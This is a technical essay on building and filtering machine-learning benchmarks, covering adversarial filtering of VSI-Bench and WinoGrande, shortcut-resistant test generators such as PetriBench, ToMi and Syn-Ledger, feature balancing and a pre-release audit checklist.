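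AFLite can harm a test set in other ways. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 language models. On MNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and the scores were so close together that a few questions could change the ranking. The ranking also depended on which one was used as the filter. Scores fell more for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. Human annotators also disagreed on a larger share of the remaining questions.

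Test generators compute their answers, so annotators can't disagree about them, but some of the answers may be wrong. Wrong answers are often hard to predict, so a filter tends to keep the questions that have them. If 5% of the answers are wrong and the designer deletes 54% of the questions, all of them with correct answers, the share of wrong answers rises to 11%.

Filtering question by question also breaks up matched pairs. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that AFLite often deleted only one of two twin sentences. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues found only 284 complete pairs among WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions. Their model scored 78.3% on all the questions but 71.5% on those in complete pairs, which implies about 84% on the rest. The sentences without a twin were evidently easier, and may contain artifacts that the filter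 missed. A designer whose test has matched pairs should keep or delete each pair as a unit.

### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues deleted 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions and released the other 2,362 as VSI-Bench-Debiased. They made this version in a pilot, where they wrote filters for each question type by hand and manually chose how many questions to delete. They later tested the automated procedure separately.

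Without the video, the video model trained on 10,000 questions about other rooms scored 44.7 on the full test and 32.0 on the remaining questions. With the video, it scored 57.1 and 48.7, so the gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

A gap can also change because a smaller test gives noisier scores. To check this, Brown and colleagues deleted 54% of the questions at random, ten times over. The average gap was 12.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a gap of 16.7 is very unlikely to be luck. The automated versions did less well:

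| Method | Questions deleted | Gap | Gap after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Automated, same number per question type as the hand-written filters | 54.0% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) | 12.4 |
| Automated, uniform across question types | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Automated, types pooled within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

The first two methods deleted the same number of questions of each type, so the extra 2 points came from better choices of which questions to delete within each type. The last method shows why the probe's own scores are poor evidence of success. It deleted the questions with the highest bias scores first, so the average score was bound to fall steadily, but the gap didn't change.

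Random deletion is a necessary control but not sufficient. Suppose a four-option test has no shortcuts, and a model scores 60% with the image and 25% without it. If the designer deletes every question the model guessed right without the image, its score without the image drops to zero. Its score with the image should stay near 60%, so the gap grows from 35 points to 60, whereas random deletion would leave it at 35. The designer therefore has to measure the gap with a model that wasn't used to choose the deletions.

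Brown and colleagues tested seven models with and without visual input and compared the gap between the two scores before and after filtering. The gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind score on the original test. It grew from 11.1 to 13.2 for InternVL3-9B, whose language model comes from a different family than the probe's. For four other models, it changed by less than a point. Those four had lower blind scores on the original test, so they probably relied less on the patterns that the filters removed.

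The deleted questions still had some value. The averages imply that the video raised the fine-tuned model's score on them by almost 9 points, from 55–56 to about 64.

Many shortcuts also remain. Training on the 10,000 questions raised the video model's blind score on VSI-Bench-Debiased from 20.2 to 32.0, a gain of 11.8 points, compared with a gain of 18.8 points on the full test. The filters removed only a little over a third of the gain the model could make without seeing the rooms.

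### MMMU as a negative control

Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU, a benchmark on which the procedure should make no difference. Their probe had learned almost nothing from its questions, so ranking them by how much training helped should be close to ranking them at random. Deleting the 100 highest-ranked of 900 questions changed the gap for one model from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random deletions of the same size, the gap averaged 6.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so 7.5 is well within the usual range.

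This result is expected, but the test is weak because it deleted only 11% of the questions. On VSI-Bench, which has strong artifacts, automated deletion of 19.5% didn't widen the gap either. A small deletion may therefore look random whether or not the benchmark has shortcuts. The blind score on MMMU was still 40.4 afterwards because this ranking doesn't target questions that a model can answer from prior knowledge.

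### The costs of deletion

VSI-Bench-Debiased has a different mix of questions from the original. The change is largest for questions about relative direction, which come in three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Options | Before | After | Deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2 | 217 | 212 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 3 | 378 | 54 | 85.7% |
| Hard | 4 | 373 | 116 | 68.9% |

The share of easy questions in this group rose from 22% to 55%. If every question counts equally, the score from random guessing rises from 34% to 40%, although the filter was meant to make guessing less useful. Weighting the levels equally avoids this, but the medium score is then based on 54 questions and has a margin of error of about 13 points. Anyone who uses the smaller test should report the three levels separately.

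The choice of probe also strongly affects which questions are deleted. Brown and colleagues compared the first 200 questions their language-model probe would delete with the first 1,000 their random forest would. The two lists shared 68 questions, while two random lists of those sizes would share about 39. Questions about object size made up 30% of the forest's list but only 2% of the language model's. One likely reason is that the language model's list ranks questions by how much training helped, and the model had already learned the sizes of most household objects before that training.

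Brown and colleagues did not rerun their probe on the questions they kept, and they warn that pruning can create new answer priors. AFLite seems to have created one on SNLI, where it left many more neutral items than contradictions. Part of the 48.5% that RoBERTa scored from the hypothesis alone may therefore come from answering "neutral". A designer should run the probe again before release, with all questions about a scene in the same fold.

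Recent papers still use VSI-Bench-Debiased, including *ReTAC* (2026), which tests a method for reasoning about space in videos. Scores on it are easy to overinterpret. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and only 6.3 points less on the debiased version, and takes this as confirmation that the models understand space instead of relying on memorised shortcuts. But in the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the score with video fell by 5.1 points for the untrained video model and by 8.4 points after it had learned the shortcuts. A drop of 6.3 points is between these two, so it fits either explanation. The models' scores on the same questions without the video would be much more informative.

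Deleting questions can't correct a wrong answer or add a missing one. VSI-Bench never asks for a count of something that occurs only once, so no subset of its counting questions will include the answer "1". *ReVSI* rebuilt the benchmark to fix such faults. It checked and corrected the object annotations in 381 scenes by hand, and added questions with the answer "1" and questions that ask for the total of two kinds of object.

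The score from always giving the most frequent answer fell from 62.1 to 52.2 on counting and from 29.9 to 17.4 on object size. But it rose from 32.0 to 40.1 on distances between objects, so the rebuild made those answers easier to guess. The new version leaves out distances under a metre, so the remaining ones probably differ less in proportion, and the scoring rule measures proportional error.

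## Designing a generator that resists shortcuts

A designer who can still change the generator can prevent many faults that would otherwise cause a benchmark to lose half of its questions. The techniques below are listed in the order a designer would use them, from choosing an answer to publishing the test. Several create small patterns of their own.

### Choosing the answer before the content

Most generators draw the content first and compute the answer afterwards, so anything that makes an answer more likely also becomes a clue to it. Suppose the red-cube generator asks only "Is there a red cube?", and half of its scenes hold three objects and half hold ten. A red cube turns up in 12% of the small scenes and 35% of the crowded ones. To get 50% "yes", the designer keeps every scene with a red cube and discards "no" scenes at random. Of 1,000 scenes, about 466 remain:

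| | 3 objects | 10 objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" scenes | 60 | 173 |
| "No" scenes before balancing | 440 | 327 |
| "No" scenes after balancing | 134 | 99 |

Answering "yes" for crowded scenes and "no" for small ones is correct on 173 + 134 = 307 of these, or 66%. Testing a blind model would not reveal this cue, because the cue is in the picture.

The designer can instead toss a coin for the answer, draw the number of objects separately, and then build a scene that fits both. Every object is drawn at random from those that aren't red cubes, except that a "yes" scene includes one red cube. The number of objects no longer depends on the answer, so the rule's accuracy falls to 50%, and the designer doesn't have to discard any scenes.

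Koussios and colleagues fix most of PetriBench's answers this way. One type of question asks whether the number of tokens in a network can grow without limit. For a "no", the program gives every place in the network a weight and only adds moves that put out no more weight than they take in, so the total weight can never rise, however large the network becomes. For a "yes", the program builds a sequence of moves that can repeat forever and leaves more tokens each time. Building networks this way is also faster than sampling random ones and running a solver on each until one has the intended answer.

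The method doesn't suit every question. PetriBench also includes questions about how many different states a network can reach within three moves. Almost any addition to the network changes that number, so the program builds the network first, and a solver then counts the states.

Choosing the answer first doesn't remove every cue either. The Label-Priority sampler for logic problems chose the answer first, and the number of rules still predicted its answers. In the new red-cube generator, every "yes" scene contains something red and many "no" scenes don't, so the rule "say yes if anything is red" scores 79%.

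### Making matched pairs

A matched pair is two items that differ in one fact and have opposite answers. The designer could copy a scene with exactly one red cube and change the cube's colour in the copy. Both scenes have the same number of objects, so the rule about crowded scenes gives the same answer for both and is right on only one. But the copy has one fewer red object, so the rule about red things still works.

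A better copy swaps the colours of two objects, so that a red cube and a blue sphere become a blue cube and a red sphere. The two scenes then have the same number of objects and the same colours, shapes and positions. A rule that uses these properties separately gives both scenes the same answer, so it gets only one of them right. To get both right, the solver has to match each colour to its shape.

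| Design | "Crowded: yes" | "Anything red: yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard surplus "no" scenes | 66% | 80% |
| Choose the answer first | 50% | 79% |
| Pairs with the cube recoloured | 50% | 78% |
| Pairs with two colours swapped | 50% | 50% |

The swap needs a second object that is neither red nor a cube. About 15% of the three-object scenes with one red cube have no such object, so the program has to drop them. The balance is unaffected, because the program also drops each scene's "no" partner. A larger problem is that every "no" scene now contains both a red object and a cube. This removes the easy "no" scenes, so the score no longer estimates how well a model does on random scenes.

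Pairs also allow a stricter score, similar to CompoSET's, that counts a pair only if both answers are right. Tossing a coin for each answer then scores 25% on average.

PetriBench uses pairs of networks for its questions about deadlock, a state in which no move is possible. One network in each pair can deadlock and the other cannot. Each part of a network needs two shared resources and takes them one at a time. In the network that can deadlock, these needs form a ring, so every part can hold one resource while it waits for one that the next part holds. In the other network, the resources have a fixed ranking and every part takes its lower-ranked one first, so no such ring can form. The two networks are similar in size and differ only in which resources each part needs.

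A generator can also make the answer depend only on the order of the sentences. ToMi generates stories that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, by Le, Boureau and Nickel, gives its pseudocode. In the simplest stories, Anne moves an object to another container and Sally leaves the room, and the program shuffles the sentences for these two events. Sally knows where the object is only if she leaves after Anne moves it. Both orders use the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell the stories apart. The program then rejects surplus stories until it has equal numbers of three types: true beliefs, false beliefs, and false beliefs about someone else's belief.

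An edit that always goes in one direction can leave a trace, as it did in the edited logic problems. Swapping two colours neither adds nor removes anything, and the program draws both pictures from scratch, so no picture looks edited.

### Keeping incidental features independent of the answer

Names, file formats and the number of objects are incidental features, which shouldn't affect the answer. To keep such a feature from predicting the answer, the generator has to give it the same distribution *within each answer*. Designers sometimes make all its values equally common overall, which isn't enough. Before balancing, exactly half of the red-cube scenes held three objects and half held ten, but the number of objects still predicted the answer.

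Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, give a simple method for evening out a feature. The program generates a candidate and keeps it with probability

(*p*ₘᵢₙ + ε) / (*p* + ε),

where *p* is the share of candidates with the same value of the feature, and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the share of the rarest value. Suppose three values have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. With ε = 0, the program keeps a seventh, a half and all of them respectively, so the values become equally common and 30% of the candidates survive. With ε = 0.1, 41% survive, but the shares are 43%, 33% and 24%. A larger ε makes generation faster and the result less even. To make the feature independent of the answer, a designer can run the procedure separately for each answer.

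Shin and colleagues tested the idea on Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid with walls and markers. A model sees five pairs of grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Their model solved 73.5% of the usual test problems. When they kept the programs but drew new grids with evenly spread sizes, walls and markers, the score fell to 27.9%. On one set of grids with markers almost everywhere and many in each cell, it was 0.04%. After they retrained the same network on grids with evenly spread features, it scored 69% on that set.

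The gain was less clear on 36 problems that people had written for students. The original model solved four and the retrained model solved seven. But when Shin and colleagues also varied the number of example grids during training, the two models solved 12 and 11, respectively. For these problems, the number of examples seems to have mattered more than the contents of the grids.

They also found a restriction that was not on their list of features: every program in the original data had at least two actions and at least one "move". The original model solved 99% of the test programs that contained only actions, with no loops or conditions. On new programs of this kind, it solved 16% of those with one action and 73% of those with eight, although the shorter ones should be easier. Adding many short programs to the training data raised these scores only to 20% and 78%.

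Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, argue that choosing features by hand often isn't enough. They worked with a list-manipulation language in which many programs accept only certain inputs. There, the method of Shin and colleagues reduced a measure of unevenness by only 10.7%. Suh and Timen instead searched for generator settings on which a model fails. They started with random limits on number size and list length, kept the settings that caused the most failures, changed these slightly, and repeated. A model retrained on the problems they found beat the others on two sets of problems meant to resemble human ones. A designer can use the same search to audit a generator, but someone still has to decide which settings it may vary, and it may find problems that are just harder.

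### Balancing several features at once

Balancing features one at a time can still leave a cue in their combination. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in Syn-Ledger, a generated test in which an AI agent searches financial records and does a calculation. Each of the 320 tasks has twelve documents, two of which contain the evidence. Five features carry no information about a document's content: filename, folder depth, rank in search results, whether the relevant record is near the top, and file format.

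Zhu and colleagues deliberately planted cues in these features. For each feature, 7/8 of the evidence documents in the released version have the favourable value, such as a short filename, compared with half of the other documents. A document with a short filename therefore has a 26% chance of being evidence, and one with a long filename has a 5% chance.

The neutral version uses all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of the five features. In each block of 32 tasks, every combination occurs on two evidence documents and ten others, so a document's chance of being evidence is 1/6 whatever its features.

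A solver can still exploit one pattern. Within a task, one evidence document and five others share one combination of feature values, and the second evidence document and the remaining five have the opposite value of every feature. A solver that has found one evidence document can therefore ignore the five that match it, leaving six candidates for the second instead of 11. Drawing each document's features independently would remove this cue, but the counts would then balance only on average.

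Zhu and colleagues used the two versions to study harnesses, which are the instructions, search rules and other code around a fixed model. HarnessEvolve is an existing method for improving a harness automatically. CHASE is their own, and it also checks whether each improvement survives changes in how the tasks look. They scored the results on 208 tasks:

| Harness | With the five cues | Without them |
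| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| Improved by HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| Improved by CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

The initial harness's fall from 82% to 15% can't be attributed to the lost cues alone, because the neutral version also makes the evidence harder to find. The evidence is more often in the second half of a document or low in the search results, and an agent may open files only six times per task, seeing three of a document's six records each time. The gains over the initial harness are more informative. HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points with the cues and 3.0 without them, and the second figure could be chance. Scoring already used different tasks from those used to improve the harness, so new tasks alone would not have exposed this difference.

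Random choices can also change what a question means. ToMi fills its stories with random objects, containers and rooms, assuming they don't affect the answer. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a story in which Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen. Oliver then moves the object to another container, and the question is where Ethan thinks it is. ToMi's answer is always the basket. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of people agreed with ToMi's answer. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because a pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, where Ethan could see it. Sclar and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding sentences that state where each container is.

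### Adding distracting material

If an item contains only what the solution needs, a solver can find the answer by elimination. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) describes PrOntoQA, a generator of short logic problems. In one problem, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The question is whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The program asks about the true conclusion or its opposite with equal probability, so "true" and "false" are equally common answers. But the rules mention "herbivorous" only once, so a solver can find that rule, check whether it contains "not", and compare it with the question without working out what Fae is.

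PrOntoQA adds distracting sentences to prevent such guesses. Here, a sentence such as "Every cow is herbivorous" would be enough, because "herbivorous" would then occur both with and without "not". The solver would have to find out which rule applies to Fae.

Saparov and He also score the model's written reasoning. Their problems use such simple sentences that a program can translate each step of the answer back into logic and check whether it follows from the earlier ones. This catches right answers with invalid proofs, but only if the model writes in the expected style.

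Distracting material works best when it is nearly relevant. The ten other documents in a Syn-Ledger task each fail one condition of the question. Two cover the wrong period, two cover the wrong organisation, two contain outdated records, two contain drafts or cancelled records, one uses the wrong accounting basis, and one has the wrong category. A solver that skips a condition may pick up a wrong number. ToMi's distracting sentences are weaker. Some describe what a character likes, dislikes, loves or hates, and a solver can learn to skip every sentence with one of those verbs.

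Adding irrelevant structure to a question changes what the test measures, because the solver also has to ignore that structure. In PetriBench, the designer can set the amount of irrelevant structure separately from the amount that decides the answer. Adding irrelevant structure to the deadlock questions lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score far more than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The ranking of two models could therefore depend on a setting unrelated to deadlock, so a designer should report scores with several amounts of irrelevant structure.

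### Varying the templates

ToMi builds its stories from six kinds of sentence, each with fixed wording. According to Sclar and colleagues, it added flexible sentence order and distracting characters to fix ToM-bAbI, an earlier generator whose patterns models could learn. Sclar and colleagues found that models trained on ToMi still failed when the stories or their wording changed slightly.

More templates make it harder to learn an answer from one fixed sentence, as long as the program chooses the template independently of the answer. If "Can you see a red cube?" goes with "yes" more often than "Is there a red cube?" does, the added wording becomes a cue to the answer. The safest order is to build the scene, fix the answer, and then pick the wording with a separate random draw from templates that suit either answer.

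Changing the structure of a problem adds more variety than rewording it. Many planning tests use one fixed puzzle, such as the Towers of Hanoi, with different starting positions. Sileo and colleagues also generate the puzzle's rules, so a model can't prepare for a particular puzzle. But random generation can introduce patterns of its own. When their program had to produce sentences or formulas of a minimum depth, ordinary random sampling tended to give deep but narrow structures, so they added a setting that forces the branches to spread. More varied problems are also harder to check, and Sileo and colleagues warn that a small share may contain errors even though they use external solvers.

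Format can affect scores even when no shortcut is involved. Koussios and colleagues gave four models the same PetriBench questions in three text formats. The models averaged 43.6% with the most compact format and 50.0% with the longest, which spells out the connections more explicitly and takes nearly four times as many tokens. If scores drop a few points after a format change, the designer should first check whether the new format is just harder to read.

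### Auditing with simple features before release

The designer can now test whether any cue remains by training a simple model on features of the finished items. For PetriBench, Koussios and colleagues counted the places, moves, connections, tokens and a few similar quantities in each network, then trained a separate linear model for each type of question with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows how far each model's accuracy was from that of a trivial baseline.

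| Question | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Can the number of tokens stay limited? | −3.8 |
| Can the network get stuck? | −4.8 |
| Is a given move impossible forever? | +4.0 |
| Can a given move always become possible again? | +2.5 |
| How many states can it reach in three moves? | +0.1 |
| What is the smallest number of moves to a target? | +1.1 |

They conclude that these simple counts provide little information about the answers. That seems right, but the test is too weak to rule out shortcuts in the benchmark. PetriBench has 600 questions of each yes-or-no type, so even a test that uses all 600 has a margin of error of about 4 points, roughly the size of the +4.0 result. The two negative results may be due to how cross-validation behaves with balanced answers and matched pairs.

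The choice of features matters more. The counts listed for the yes-or-no questions all describe the whole network, and none describes the move a question is about. When that move can never happen, the program has always made it require tokens from two places on one loop that can't both hold tokens at once. A model that learned to recognise this arrangement could answer without exploring the network. That inference is valid in this case, but a model might also learn some accidental feature of how the program draws the arrangement.

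A linear model can also miss a rule that combines several features, as a simple classifier did on CLadder. A designer should therefore read the generator's code, turn each of its decisions into a feature, and train a random forest on all of them. For the red-cube generator, these features would include the number of objects, the number of red objects, the number of cubes, the position of the first object in the stored list, and the template.

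The audit also needs a positive control. The designer can plant a weak cue, as Zhu and colleagues did with filenames, and check that the audit detects it. If the audit misses a cue worth 5 points, it needs more items or a better model.

### Withholding the generator or some templates

Publishing the generator lets others train models on its output. Koussios and colleagues released their questions and generator, and they advise testers to generate new questions in case the old ones end up in training data. Sileo and colleagues call their data immune to contamination because every item is new. New items prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but a model trained on the generator's output can still learn its patterns.

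Keeping the program private gives better protection, but then nobody else can look for mistakes in it. The puzzle generator mentioned in the first section had one hard-coded wrong solution, which came to light because the code was public. Secrecy also weakens with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

As a compromise, the designer can publish the program with most of its templates and withhold the rest. If a model scores much better on the published templates than on similar withheld ones, it has probably learned something specific to them. The designer should assign templates to the two groups at random so that neither group is harder on average. The comparison needs a fair number of templates. With 100 templates in each group, ten items per template, a score of about 80%, and the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier between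 items from the same template, the margin of error on the difference is almost 7 points.

### A release checklist

The checks below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. A designer who discards or edits items because of one check needs to repeat the earlier ones, because the changes can affect how common each answer is.

| Check | What it would miss |
| --- | --- |
| Recompute every answer from the finished text or picture with a second program | Items that people understand differently from both programs, like the apple in the pantry |
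| Count the answers within each question type and template | Cues in the content, such as crowded scenes |
| Remove or replace each necessary part and confirm that the answer changes | Easier routes to the answer that use the same parts |
| Confirm that the two items in each matched pair differ only in the deciding fact | Cues in how the program creates that fact |
| Run the intended solution with a step left out, and count how often the answer stays the same | Shortcuts that don't resemble the intended solution |
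| Train a blind model, with each pair or scene kept in one fold | Rules that need the picture or combine several parts of the input |
| Train a random forest on features taken from the program's own decisions | Features that nobody listed, such as the missing one-action programs in Karel |
| Ask people to answer a random sample | Faults in fewer than about 3% of items, if the sample has 100 |
| Test models on items from a second sampler or in a second format | Cues that both versions share |
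| Compare published with withheld templates | Patterns common to both groups, and differences too small for the number of templates |
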